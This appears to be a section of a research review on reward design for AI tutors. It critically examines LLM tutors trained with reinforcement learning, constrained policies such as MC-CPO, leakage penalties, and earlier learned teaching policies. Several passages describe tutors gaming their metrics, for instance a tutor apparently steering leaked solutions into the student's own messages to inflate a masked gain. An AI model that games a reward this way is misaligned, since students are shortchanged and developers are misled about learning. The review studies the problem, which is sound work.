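Among these tutors, the masked gain on the tutored problem distinguishes telling from teaching fairly clearly. It was about 0.2 for the three tutors that almost always gave away the solution and more than 0.4 for the rest. A student who has been told everything probably writes little, so it has little to use once the mask is applied.

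The tutor trained without gates breaks this pattern. It handed over 61% of solutions and still gained 0.38 on the tutored problem. If it had gained 0.20 in conversations where it handed over the solution and 0.43 in the others, as the table suggests, its average gain would have been about 0.29. One explanation is that it had learned to get the solution into the student's messages after giving it away. The comparison is rough, since the models differ in size and a quarter of the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's conversations ran out of space. Still, one would expect this kind of result from optimising a measure that had worked well on tutors not trained against it.

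### How much of the gain comes from teaching?

The gain on new problems varies little between competent tutors, from 0.19 to 0.29. Even the two 7-billion-parameter tutors, which handed over most solutions and made many mistakes, produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, and they don't rely on the gain to rank tutors.

The formula may also inflate the measured gain, because it divides rises in solve rate by the room for improvement but leaves falls as they are. Suppose a student starts with a solve rate of 0.5, and half of a tutor's conversations raise it to 0.7 while the other half lower it to 0.3. The gains are +0.4 and −0.2, which average +0.1 even though the average solve rate hasn't changed, so a tutor whose effects are merely erratic would appear to teach.

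It would help to add a control group in which the student works on the first problem alone and then takes the test. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain et al., 2026) includes one, with a different frozen student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A tutor model could interrupt the student once while it worked on a mathematics problem, a piece of faulty code or a brain teaser. When tutors interrupted, the student's accuracy on that problem rose by 20 points on average. The student then attempted a variant that needed the same skill.

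| Accuracy on the variant, compared with no preparation | Mathematics | Code | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first problem alone | −1 point | −3 points | +3 points |
| After the first problem with a tutor's help | −2 points | −4 points | +4 points |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The help improved performance on the current problem but had no detectable effect on the next one, even with the tutor's words still in view. Teo and colleagues suggest that the tutors' corrections were too specific to carry over. With only 100 pairs in each subject, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. EDUARDO's tutors have up to 11 messages and train for this test, so their larger gains are plausible. But without a control of this kind, we can't tell how much of a 0.25 gain is due to the tutor.

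### Teaching habits that the reward changed indirectly

The reward contains no term for any particular way of teaching, so changes in a tutor's habits give some idea of what the reward favours. Macina and colleagues looked for such changes with a benchmark from Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*. The benchmark stops a real tutoring session at a moment chosen by experienced teachers, then has a model take over as tutor for three messages while another model plays the student. A judge then sorts the tutor's moves into 13 kinds.

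The 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves changed as follows over 100 such moments:

| Move | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Guiding questions | 23.2 | 41.4 |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Praise and reassurance | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The gates penalise too much explaining and answer-giving, so those moves were bound to become less common and others more common. If the other moves had all grown in proportion, requests for justification would have reached about 13%. They reached 21.8%, so something favoured them in particular. The mask is a likely cause, because a student who explains a step writes down reasoning that it can use in the test.

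Macina and colleagues describe this as the tutor discovering a good practice for itself, but the practice may have come as much from its training instructions. Those instructions included advice to let the student choose the method, and a note that students best remember what they put into their own words. The tutor kept the habit on the benchmark, where the instructions contained no such advice, so training had made it part of the model.

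The largest increase was in guiding questions, which Zhang and colleagues define as questions that funnel a student towards an answer without asking for independent justification. This increase is also less encouraging than it sounds, because some of these questions are good teaching but with others the tutor does the student's thinking in small steps. Their benchmark also scores how often a tutor challenges a student who is ready for it. Training raised this score from 0.31 to 0.44, while telling the untrained model what the benchmark measured raised it to 0.60.

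These figures depend on automated labels, which are least reliable for the tutoring moves that matter most here. In Zhang and colleagues' checks, language models detected only 43% to 55% of the moments when teachers saw a tutor push for more rigorous thinking. If the labeling model misses such moves equally often before and after training, requests for justification still doubled, but their true share is uncertain.

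### The tutor that never steps back

After training, the tutor also completely stopped withdrawing its help to let the student work alone. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the length of an episode, which covers one problem and one test. Learning to work without help benefits a student over many problems, but the tutor's reward stops after the first.

Suppose a guiding question raises the student's chance of passing the next test by 2 percentage points and does nothing for later problems. Independent work adds nothing on the next test but 1 point on each of the ten problems after it. Over all eleven problems, independent work adds a total of 10 points and the question adds 2, but a policy rewarded only for the next test will learn to ask the question every time.

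Three messages give a tutor little time to step back, so the zero might exaggerate the change. But the longer training conversations show a change in the same direction. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model ended 82% of them itself, after about seven messages on average. The trained model ended 53% and averaged between nine and ten messages, and the rest of its conversations ran until the limit. The discount $\gamma$ applies to long messages but not to long conversations, so continuing doesn't reduce the tutor's reward and gives the student more chances to write something useful.

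This is a smaller case of the problem that the transfer test was meant to solve. The tutor neglects what the reward leaves out, as the economic models of teaching to the test predict. It isn't clearly reward hacking, because nobody measured whether the lost independence did any harm. The reward also leaves out praise, but praise takes up little space in a message, and its share hardly changed. Stepping back takes a turn that the tutor could have used to raise the score, so training removed it.

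Adding more problems to each episode would not be enough. The student retains nothing outside the text in view, so a tutor could benefit from making it more independent only if the student carried its notes from one problem to the next.

### How far the results reach

The comparison between versions uses one training run per version, at the smallest model size. The intervals around the results were computed by resampling the test problems, so they don't include the variation between training runs. In one case among TutorRL's tutors, a higher penalty went with 8 points more leakage, apparently by chance. The gates' 30-point effect is probably too large to be chance variation of this kind, but the 16-point effect of testing on a new problem is less certain.

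The evidence that each part improves teaching is weaker still. It comes largely from MathTutorBench's scoring model. Zhang and colleagues point out that this model learned to score messages that support the student higher than ones that give the answer away, so it would give higher scores to a tutor trained with a handover gate whether or not students learned more. On a second set of conversations, from the Eedi tutoring platform, it scored the version without gates above the human teacher in 74.0% of cases and the full version above the teacher in 72.4%.

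The learning gains were measured on a single frozen student model, using problems in one subject that share a method with the problem just taught. The tutor may have adapted to that model's particular mistakes. The benchmark of teaching moments used another simulated student, but it scored the tutor's behaviour rather than what the student could do afterwards.

No published test has had people learn from an EDUARDO tutor, which is normal for the field. Of the 88 studies that *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined, ten measured human learning and one met its strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) showed that such tests are possible on a large scale when it tested middle-school students a week after they had practised. A student tested a week later has no transcript to consult, so a copied solution helps only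 if the student learned something from it.

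## Can limits on the tutor's actions do what the reward cannot?

A developer who can't find a reward worth maximising can keep a flawed one and restrict what the policy may do to earn it. SmartTutor's minimum cognitive demand was one such limit. Limits can change how a tutor behaves, but it is harder to show that students learn more as a result.

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the states, actions and reward of the ordinary kind and adds costs. A cost $c_i(s,a)$ might be 1 whenever the tutor states an answer and 0 otherwise. If $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the total cost a policy can expect to run up, and $d_i$ is the budget for that cost, the problem is

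$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

A common way to solve it is to put a price $\lambda_i$ on each cost and train the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)$$

The program raises a price while its cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under budget.

In the earlier TutorRL example, where leaking earned 1 and honest guidance 0.4, a fixed penalty stopped all the leaks if it was above 0.6 and none if it was below. If the developer instead sets a limit that allows leaks in 10% of conversations, the penalty rises until it is close to 0.6, and the tutor leaks about one time in ten, for an average reward of 0.46. The developer has to decide how much leakage is acceptable but no longer has to guess the right penalty.

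But the budget applies to the average rate of leaked answers, so a tutor can stay within it while leaking answers only on the hardest problems. The weakest students could then receive most of the leaked answers.

### Penalties, filters and masks

A penalty lowers the reward when the policy takes a forbidden action, so the policy will still take that action if the gain exceeds the penalty. A filter blocks forbidden actions only after training, when the tutor is in use. A mask removes them during training too, so the policy learns which of the remaining actions is best. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, masking the first raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33.

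Masking requires a program that can recognise a forbidden action before the tutor takes it. This is easy when the tutor picks from a list of concepts, but harder when it writes messages, because a judge has to read each message to check whether it leaks.

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, April 2026) combines a mask with priced costs. The name stands for mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimization. The policy's only reward is the student's engagement, which in the main simulations includes a bonus for novelty and a deduction for difficulty. The mask opens a concept $v$ only when the student's mastery estimate $K(u)$ has reached a threshold $\theta$ for every prerequisite $u$:

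$$\mathcal{A}_f(s)=\{a_v : K(u)\ge\theta\ \text{ for every prerequisite } u \text{ of } v\}$$

The main experiments set $\theta$ at 0.7. Three costs apply to the rest of the tutor's behavior: one for too little progress in mastery, one for too little cognitive demand, and one for earning engagement reward without any gain in mastery.

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that preventing reward hacking requires structural limits rather than penalties. But their mask guarantees only that students don't meet a concept before its prerequisites. It still allows a cheerful message that teaches nothing, because such a message doesn't violate the prerequisite order. Only the costs can discourage these messages, and they work as penalties whose weights adjust during training.

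### When a filter acts too late

Olukola and Rahimi also argue that filtering a finished policy can be strictly worse than training within the limits. In their example, a tutor's first action can be a hack worth 1 point, a safe action worth nothing, or a teaching action that earns nothing at first but leads to a second step worth, say, 0.6. A policy trained without limits always takes the hack, so it never learns that teaching is better than the safe action. If a filter then blocks the hack and falls back on the safe action, the lesson earns 0 instead of the 0.6 that a policy trained within the limits would earn.

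This result depends on what the filter substitutes for a blocked action. A filter that replaced the hack with the teaching action would lose nothing, and the paper's formal condition on filters seems to allow that choice. The accompanying experiment has the same weakness. Its only two actions were the hack and a teaching action worth 0.6, so a filter that replaced the hack with teaching would have earned 0.6. The reported figure was 0.0005, roughly what the policy would earn from the one time in a thousand that it already chose to teach, so the filter apparently blocked the hack and put nothing in its place.

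The claim is still right, as a different example shows. Suppose a tutor first opens either a badge game or a fractions lesson, both of which are allowed and earn nothing by themselves. After the game, the tutor can hand out badges, which is worth 1 point but forbidden, or set a short quiz worth 0.1. After the fractions lesson, it can set an exercise worth 0.6. A policy trained without limits opens the game to get to the badges. The filter allows the game and blocks only the badges, which leaves the quiz worth 0.1. A policy trained with the badges masked opens the fractions lesson and earns 0.6.

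A larger experiment compared the methods on five concepts, each a prerequisite for the next, in lessons of five steps. Teaching a concept earned a reward of 0.6, whether or not the student already knew it. A student who had not mastered the concept learned it 80% of the time. A hack earned a reward of 1 and taught nothing. The last column of the table follows from the reported costs.

| Policy | Engagement reward | Steps spent on the hack (%) | Steps that raised mastery (%) |
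|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 4.77 | 93 | 5 |
| Filtered after training | 2.94 | 0 | 26 |
| MC-CPO | 3.54 | 30 | 47 |

All of MC-CPO's extra reward over filtering came from the 30% of steps it spent on the hack, because no policy can earn more than 2.94 here without hacking. Olukola and Rahimi present that extra reward as an advantage, but MC-CPO's real advantage was that it taught better. The filtered policy never hacked, but it spent most of its steps on concepts the student already knew, because they earned as much reward as new ones. MC-CPO's costs discouraged this repetition, although it still fell well short of the 80% that ideal teaching would reach.

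### Simulated students built from logs

The paper's best-known results come from two sets of records, one from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, and the other, XES3G5M, from a Chinese mathematics tutoring platform. Compared with a policy without limits, MC-CPO raised the average mastery gain per episode by 18.3% on Junyi Academy and by 54.0% on XES3G5M.

Both policies taught only simulated students. Olukola and Rahimi reduced each platform's material to 14 concepts and derived the prerequisites from its curriculum. For Junyi, they ordered exercises within a topic from easy to hard, and for XES3G5M, they used the order of topics in the platform's learning routes. They turned 5,000 student histories from each platform into mastery estimates that change gradually with each new record. The simulations ran in the same program as the paper's artificial curriculum, with the same learning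 rate of 0.08 and the same threshold.

It is unclear how much the logs influenced these simulated students. Without limits, the policy's average reward, hacking score and all three costs on XES3G5M match the results from an artificial curriculum of 15 concepts to every digit that both tables report. Two different groups of students would be very unlikely to produce five identical averages.

The mastery gains are also small in absolute terms. They must be totals across concepts, since the highest, 1.226, exceeds the maximum for one concept. On Junyi, the total rose by about an eighth of a concept, from 0.729 to 0.862. On XES3G5M, it rose by less than half a concept from 0.796. The paper calls mastery gain an independent check on its results, but two of MC-CPO's costs penalise a lack of mastery gain, so the policy was trained directly to increase it.

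MC-CPO missed its budgets on Junyi in all ten runs. Olukola and Rahimi describe these budgets as especially tight, but a cost had to fall by only 1% to pass, because they set each budget at 90% of what the cost was without limits and then allowed a 10% overrun. The demand cost did not fall, and the cost for too little progress rose by 5%.

The comparison with penalties is weaker still. On the artificial 15-concept curriculum, a policy trained with a fixed penalty behaved exactly like one trained without it. The penalised policy's reward was engagement minus half the progress cost and the full cost for engagement without learning. By the reported averages, it scored about 7.0 on that reward, while MC-CPO's policy would have scored about 9.2. Training with the penalty therefore failed to find a higher-scoring policy, which points to a failure of that training and gives little evidence about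 whether penalties can work.

The evaluation did not test a policy with the mask but no costs, so we can't tell which part of the method produced the gains. It also did not test a policy rewarded for mastery, which would have shown whether the simulation needed limits at all. It may not have, since SmartTutor's mastery-only policy did about as well as its constrained one.

### Correct answers without an upgrade

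Olukola and Rahimi say that the problem MC-CPO addresses is already visible in real tutoring systems. They report engagement without a mastery gain in 26.5% of interactions on Junyi (90,485 of 340,988) and 3.1% on XES3G5M (6,269 of 199,605). The abstract links these rates to more than 21 million interactions, but the counts behind them are much smaller.

On Junyi, an interaction counts if the student answers correctly and the platform doesn't register a mastery upgrade. Whether this indicates a problem depends on what it takes to earn an upgrade, which the paper doesn't define, though the platform's history gives some idea. EduData's *Junyi*, a guide to an earlier release of the records, explains that Junyi was built on Khan Academy's open-source code and used Khan Academy's method to decide when a student was proficient. *EduQate* (2024), which used the Junyi data to model how students learn,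 counts the attempts a student makes before the proficiency flag appears.

Those attempts can include many right answers. Khan Academy's *New way for skills to count as "Practiced"* describes an older rule that required a set number of correct answers in a row in most exercises. Under Khan Academy's mastery levels, a student can become proficient by answering every question in an exercise correctly. If an upgrade takes five right answers in a row, the first four bring no upgrade, even though the student is making normal progress.

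In the earlier Junyi release, 82.8% of about 26 million records show a correct first attempt, but only 4.6% show proficiency, so at least 78% are correct answers without proficiency. The rule in *MC-CPO* would count these as engagement without learning.

The 26.5% figure comes from a newer release, and the upgrade rule may have changed. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of the field, dates the older records to 2010–2015 and the newer ones to 2018–2019. Olukola and Rahimi report that an average of 65% of answers in the newer data were correct. If 26.5% of interactions were correct without an upgrade, then about six in ten correct answers led to one. Upgrades would then be much easier to earn than proficiency used to be, and the rate would mostly reflect how far apart the platform sets its levels.

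Upgrades can still be informative over a longer period. Khan Academy measures learning by the number of skills students bring to proficiency, and looks for measures that correlate with scores on an outside mathematics test. But a single right answer that brings no upgrade isn't evidence that the student learned nothing.

The XES3G5M rate measures something different because Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery there from the answers themselves. Each right answer moves the estimate 8% of the way towards 1, so it almost always raises the estimate. The 3.1% probably consists of students whose estimates were already near the top. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the gap between the two rates to differences between the students, who answered 83% of questions correctly on XES3G5M, but the different definitions of mastery explain the gap at least as well.

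There is also no sign that a learned policy chose these exercises. The earlier Junyi records include whether a student reached an exercise through a topic icon and whether the system had suggested it from a map of prerequisites. Olukola and Rahimi don't identify a policy trained by reinforcement learning on either platform, so the logs can't be evidence of reward hacking.

### More leakage with a penalty than without

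A July 2026 experiment seems to support the case against penalties. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters to respond to Chinese primary-school children's science questions by guiding them with questions. After the tutor had imitated 797 sample dialogues, reinforcement learning adjusted it to maximise

$$R=0.4\,R_{\text{cog}}+0.4\,R_{\text{eng}}-\gamma\,R_{\text{dir}}$$

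$R_{\text{cog}}$ is higher when a judge model rates the tutor's reply as demanding deeper thinking than the child's question. $R_{\text{eng}}$ rewards features such as analogies and rhetorical questions, which correlated with follow-up questions in the platform's logs. $R_{\text{dir}}$ is the share of the question's key scientific terms that the tutor introduces before the child uses them.

The researchers trained one version with the penalty ($\gamma=0.2$) and one without it ($\gamma=0$), then tested both on 30 new questions with a simulated child.

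| Tutor | Dialogues with a leaked term | Child reached the idea without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Trained with the penalty | 7 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Trained without the penalty | 4 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Leakage was 13.3% without the penalty and 23.3% with it, a difference of three dialogues. If both tutors leaked equally often, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time in samples of this size. A 95% interval for the penalty's effect on leakage runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 29. The difference in successful dialogues is stronger evidence, but chance would produce one that large about one time in five. These calculations also leave out variation between training runs, and the comparison has only one run with the penalty and one without.

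Other results in the paper suggest that this variation is large. Wang and colleagues tried nine combinations of reward weights and scored each by its success rate minus half its leakage rate. Every combination with a penalty weight of at least 0.2 and an engagement weight of at most 0.4 scored below zero. The penalised tutor in the table has weights of 0.2 and 0.4, yet scores 0.317. Either small changes in the weights have very large effects, or the results vary a lot from run to run.

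Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words that would have been useful cues, but they did not test this. The penalty may also have been too small to matter. If a question has four key terms, leaking one lowers the reward by $0.2\times0.25=0.05$, while raising the judged depth of thinking by one level out of six raises it by $0.4\times0.2=0.08$. A tutor that sounded one level deeper by naming the concept would receive a higher reward overall.

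In the larger TutorRL experiment, by contrast, every penalty tested was associated with far less leakage than no penalty. The 30-question result is too weak to show that leakage penalties generally backfire, but it is a reason to measure a penalty's effect in each new system.

Wang and colleagues also tried something close to a filter, applying limits on key terms to a different model only when it wrote its replies. The model leaked in 2 of 30 dialogues, and the child reached the idea without a leak in 12. This fits the concern that blocking leaks doesn't teach a tutor what to do instead, but the comparison is only suggestive because the model was different.

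### Foreseen failures and useful detours

A limit can stop only the behaviour its designer thought to describe. Four challenges and six messages of encouragement would exactly meet SmartTutor's minimum average demand of 0.4, even though the six messages teach nothing. A policy rewarded for engagement still optimises for engagement within its limits, so it can meet every limit without teaching as well as it could.

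Limits are most dependable when a program can check them directly. A program can count how many hints a tutor has given, but it can only estimate whether a student is ready for the next concept. MC-CPO's guarantee about prerequisites therefore applies to the mastery estimate. If students can guess the answers to a set of items, the estimate rises and the mask lets the tutor move on to the next concept with students who aren't ready for it.

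Olukola and Rahimi tested this dependence by adding random errors to the mastery estimates. Even when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the policy stayed within its budgets and its reward fell by less than 0.4%. But they added the errors only after training, when the policy could no longer learn to exploit them. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many steps, whereas easily guessed items push the estimate in one direction.

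Some of the limits would also discourage good teaching. MC-CPO's costs count practice that doesn't raise mastery as a failure, so they would penalize the extra trials that helped people in Krueger's word-list experiment. A limit on slow progress would also penalize mixed practice. A budget allows some of this practice, but a mask allows no exceptions, so it would stop a tutor from showing a student a harder problem to explain why the easier skill is worth learning.

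The mask is most restrictive for students who learn slowly. The kind of estimate used for XES3G5M hovers around 0.65, just below the threshold, for a student who steadily answers 65% of questions correctly. The next concept becomes available only after a lucky run of correct answers, and a few mistakes can make it unavailable again. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that slower learners may get less varied teaching, and recommend checking how quickly new concepts become available to different groups of students.

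## Can a policy be rewarded for what real students still know later?

A developer can reward lasting learning by testing students some time after the lesson. Atkinson built one of the first learned teaching policies for this kind of test, and it beat every alternative he tried.

Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, had 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German spend about two hours learning 84 German nouns. On each of 336 trials, the student saw a list of 12 words, tried to translate one, and then saw the right answer. A week later, every student took a test on all 84 words. The four groups of 30 differed only in how the word for each trial was chosen. One group got random words, and students in another chose their own. For the other two groups, a computer chose the words using a model of memory, which treated all words as equally hard for one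 group and gave each word its own difficulty for the other.

In the model, each word is in one of three states. The student can translate a permanent word and will go on knowing it. The student can also translate a temporary word, but may lose it after making mistakes on other words. The student can't translate an unknown word at all. Atkinson assumed that only permanent words would survive the week, so the computer tried to end the session with as many of them as possible. On each trial it picked the word most likely to become permanent if practised, which is the word with the highest value of

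$$x\,\Pr(\text{temporary})+y\,\Pr(\text{unknown})$$

Here $x$ is the chance that one round of practice makes a temporary word permanent, and $y$ is the same chance for an unknown word. The computer planned only one trial ahead because planning further took too much computing time.

Under the same model, different teaching would be best for an immediate test. Suppose $x$ is 0.4, $y$ is 0.3, and practice makes an unknown word temporary with probability 0.4. The table shows how much one last round of practice raises the chance of a right answer on each test.

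| State before practice | Test a week later | Test straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Temporary | 0.4 | 0 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |

Practising a temporary word helps most on the later test but doesn't help on the immediate one, because the student would get the word right anyway. But the computer can't observe the states directly, and students answer temporary and permanent words equally well. If a word that a student keeps getting right is equally likely to be either, practising it is worth only 0.2 on the later test, less than practising an unknown word. The computer therefore tended to pick words the students didn't know.

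| How the word was chosen | Rank on right answers in the session | Right a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, separate difficulties | 4th | 79% |
| Student's choice | 3rd | 58% |
| Computer, equal difficulties | 2nd | 54% |
| At random | 1st | 38% |

The best strategy looked worst while students were learning, and the whole ranking reversed on the later test. A developer who rewarded right answers during the session would have picked random order, which left students knowing less than half as many words as the best strategy did. Atkinson pointed out that the best strategy's high error rate went against a then widely accepted principle of programmed instruction, associated with the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

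This reversal may not be due to forgetting, because the groups' scores during the session covered different words. The computer and the students chose words that the students hadn't mastered. An immediate test of all 84 words might have ranked the strategies correctly, but Atkinson didn't give one. The later test also used the same word pairs as the lesson, so it measured retention, not transfer.

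Atkinson didn't train the policy on students' later scores, either. He estimated the model's 420 parameters, five for each word, from a pilot group that practised in random order. The policy then maximised the number of words that were permanently learned according to the model, and Atkinson tested students a week later to check whether the model was right. The results depended heavily on the model's details. When the computer used the same five parameters for every word, its students did slightly worse than those who chose words for themselves.

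### Forty-one studies with real students

Later experiments have often repeated Atkinson's success when teaching vocabulary, but seldom when teaching school subjects. After their own two policies failed to beat the baseline, the researchers behind the fractions tutor looked for every experiment that had tested a learned sequencing policy on real students. Their 2019 review covers 41 studies from 34 papers.

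In 21 of the 41 studies, at least one learned policy significantly beat every baseline on some outcome, usually a post-test or the time students took to reach mastery. Ten studies found no significant difference, four found that the learned policy beat some baselines but not all, four found a benefit only for lower-performing students, and one found that the baseline did better. The review at one point gives the successes as 21 out of 36, but that total can't be right, because the five categories add up to 40, one short of the 41 studies. The success rate is 51% out of 41, compared with 58% out of 36.

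Two of the 21 successes appear to be ADVISOR and Refraction's policy, which improved proxy measures without evidence that students learned more. Without these two, learned policies succeeded in 19 of 39 studies, just under half.

Success depended heavily on what the policy had to choose:

- In flashcard tasks like Atkinson's, where each item is separate from the others, learned policies won in 11 of 14 studies. The two studies that found no difference used a model without forgetting. In the one defeat, a policy based on Atkinson's model lost to one based on a newer psychological model.
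- When policies chose between types of activity, such as a worked example or a problem, they won in four of ten studies. In another four, only lower-performing students benefited.
- When policies ordered topics that build on each other, as most school courses do, no study found a clear win.

The reviewers think differences in the available psychological theory explain much of this pattern. Researchers have studied memory for separate items for over a century, so a policy for flashcards can start from a good model. There is no comparable theory of how learning one part of mathematics affects learning another, and estimating those effects from data alone may take an enormous number of students.

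Many of the benefits also came from weak comparisons. The review counts 24 studies that found a benefit for all students or for the weaker ones, though its categories imply 25. In 17 of the 24, the learned policy was compared only with random order or with other learned policies that nobody had shown to work well. The same was true of six of the 17 studies that found no such benefit. Random order isn't always a bad way to teach, since it spaces out vocabulary practice fairly evenly. But few schools order their lessons at random, so doing better than random order doesn't show that a policy would improve on what schools do now.

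The results were poorer in classrooms. Of 15 classroom studies, three found a clear benefit and four found a benefit that depended on the student. More recently, Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin (2025) tested a children's reading tutor they had trained with deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy as a neural network. Children in both groups read significantly better afterwards, with no significant difference between them, and motivation fell in both groups.

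### One number per student

Hardly any of these policies learned directly from what students knew weeks later, partly because a test gives only one score per student, and that score depends on much besides the tutor. Suppose a hint raises a later test score by 1 point out of 100, and students' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a developer would need about 7,000 students, half of them chosen at random to receive the hint.

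The effects of teaching decisions often don't simply add up. A hint may help only after a certain explanation, or only students who have made a certain mistake. If the effects did add up, the same students could help to evaluate many other decisions. When they don't, the number of possibilities to evaluate grows very quickly. If a tutor can give the 12 activities of a short course in any order and stop at any point, there are about 1.3 billion possible sequences.

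A single score also doesn't show which teaching decisions produced it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If a student does well after three good explanations and one confusing one, a basic learning algorithm makes all four more likely. It corrects this only after many other students have received the confusing explanation and done worse. What students do between the lesson and the test adds more noise. Atkinson told his students not to rehearse the words during the week, but a school would be unlikely to want to discourage practice.

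Waiting for results also slows training. If a policy needs 100 rounds of adjustment and the test scores for each round take a week to arrive, training takes almost two years.

Students who never take the later test can also distort the reward. Suppose two tutors each start with 100 students. With the patient tutor, 90 take the test and average 60 points. The demanding tutor drives away its weaker students, so only 50 take the test, and they average 70. A policy rewarded on the average score of those who take the test would learn to be demanding. Counting each missing score as zero puts the patient tutor ahead, 54 to 35, but it treats everyone who left as having learned nothing. It also makes attendance part of the reward, as the Kenyan prize formula did.

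### Telling or asking in a physics tutor

Some researchers have trained policies on test gains, usually measured at the end of the session. In reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives only at the end is called a delayed reward, even if the test immediately follows the lesson. A policy trained on delayed rewards may therefore not have been trained on tests given well after the lesson.

Min Chi and colleagues used delayed rewards to train a physics tutor. At each step of a problem, the policy decided whether to tell the student the next step or ask for it, and whether to ask for a justification. Its reward was based on the student's gain from pre-test to post-test, so all the decisions in a session received the same reward. To make training feasible, the researchers gave the policy only a few choices and described each student's situation with a small set of features.

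They chose among several such descriptions by comparing the reward each one predicted for its best policy. This method favours overestimates, for the same reason that the highest of 155 noisy estimates is usually too high. In a 2010 experiment, the model did overestimate how well the learned policy would do with students. Another policy in that experiment was trained to earn as little reward as possible. Comparing the two can show whether the choice between telling and asking matters at all, but not whether the learned policy is better than ordinary good teaching.

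### A policy that learned to assign less

In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on real students' test gains while the course was running. The course taught elementary linear algebra to Amazon employees and took at most 90 minutes. After a pre-test of six problems, the policy chose among 12 activities, such as videos and worked examples, and decided when to give the post-test.

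The program earned 1 point as soon as it assigned an activity. After the post-test, it earned 1 more point, plus 1 for each problem that the student had got wrong before and now got right, and lost 1.2 for each activity it had assigned. If $G$ is the number of newly solved problems and $H$ the number of activities, the total is

$$H+\big(1+G-1.2H\big)=1+G-0.2H$$

An activity was worth assigning if it added more than 0.2 newly solved problems on average. The temporary point for each activity encouraged the untrained policy to try longer and more varied courses, so that its first students wouldn't get too little teaching.

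Of the 1,987 people who enrolled, the learned policy chose activities for 1,830, another 91 had to complete all 12 activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 chose their own. Among those who finished, students taught by the learned policy gained significantly more than those who followed the fixed order, while completing fewer activities. They gained about as much as students who chose their own activities. But students who chose their own dropped out significantly more often, and Bassen and colleagues suggest that this group's gains may look good partly because less motivated people had left.

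Bassen and colleagues measured dropout but didn't include it in the reward, though they propose adding a penalty for it in future work. The omission could have been serious, because the program subtracted the 1.2 points per activity only after the post-test. If training had included unfinished courses, a student who left after eight activities would have added 8 points to the reward, whereas one who completed the same eight and newly solved three problems would have added 2.4. The paper doesn't explain how training treated unfinished courses. The policy evidently didn't exploit the omission, since it assigned fewer activities as training went on.

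The policy mainly learned to assign less, reducing the average from about ten activities to about four while test gains stayed level. Cutting six activities raised the reward by 1.2 points, as much as getting a student to solve 1.2 more problems. This was a real improvement in efficiency if the students remembered the material equally well later, but nobody tested that. A policy that is penalized for each activity and not rewarded for retention would remove the kind of extra practice that helped people in Krueger's word-list experiment. Some students complained that the course was too short, and these complaints became more common as it continued.

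The pre-test and post-test were also identical, so the reward did not measure transfer. The policy would have earned the same reward for a video that explained vectors in general as for one that happened to cover the six test problems, if both led to the same number of right answers. Students saw no feedback on the test until the end, which prevented them from memorising the answers. The reward also excluded any problem that a student got right at first and wrong later. Bassen and colleagues did this to reduce the effect of lucky guesses and slips, but as a result the policy lost no reward when an activity confused a student about something they had understood.

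### Rewarding progress along the way

A learning-progress reward gives the policy feedback before the final test. After each activity, the program rewards the policy for the rise in an estimate of what the student knows, such as the mastery estimate from knowledge tracing. SmartTutor's mastery-only policy used this kind of reward.

If the only reward is the change in estimated mastery at each step, the rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first. For example, if the estimate goes from 0.3 to 0.5, down to 0.4, and up to 0.8, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, which total 0.5, or 0.8 minus 0.3. The policy is therefore rewarded for ending with a high mastery estimate, which it can achieve with items that are easy to guess. Rewarding only the rises is worse, because the same lesson would total 0.6 and the policy would gain from letting the estimate fall in order to raise it again.

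Progress payments are safer as an addition to a reward for the final test, in a method called potential-based shaping. The program gives each state $s$ of the lesson a value $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward when the lesson moves from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The potential at the very end, after the final test, is set to zero. With no discount ($\gamma=1$), the extra payments over a whole lesson then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The tutor can't change where the student started, so the extra payments lower every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

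For example, let the potential be a prediction of the student's score on a test in three weeks. The prediction starts at 40. An explanation raises it to 55, so the policy receives a reward of 15. A mistake then lowers it to 50, for a reward of −5. If the student scores 60 on the test, the final reward is 60 minus the predicted 50, or 10. The rewards add up to 20, which is the actual score minus the first prediction. The policy did not have to wait three weeks to learn that the explanation probably helped.

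Suppose a policy uses guessable items to push the prediction from 40 to 80, while the student learns nothing and still scores 40. The policy earns 40 during the lesson and loses 40 at the end, so the false progress earns it nothing overall. A poor prediction can therefore slow or misdirect training for a time, but it can't make guessable items the best strategy. Bassen and colleagues' temporary point for each activity works the same way when there is no discount, with the number of activities so far as the potential.

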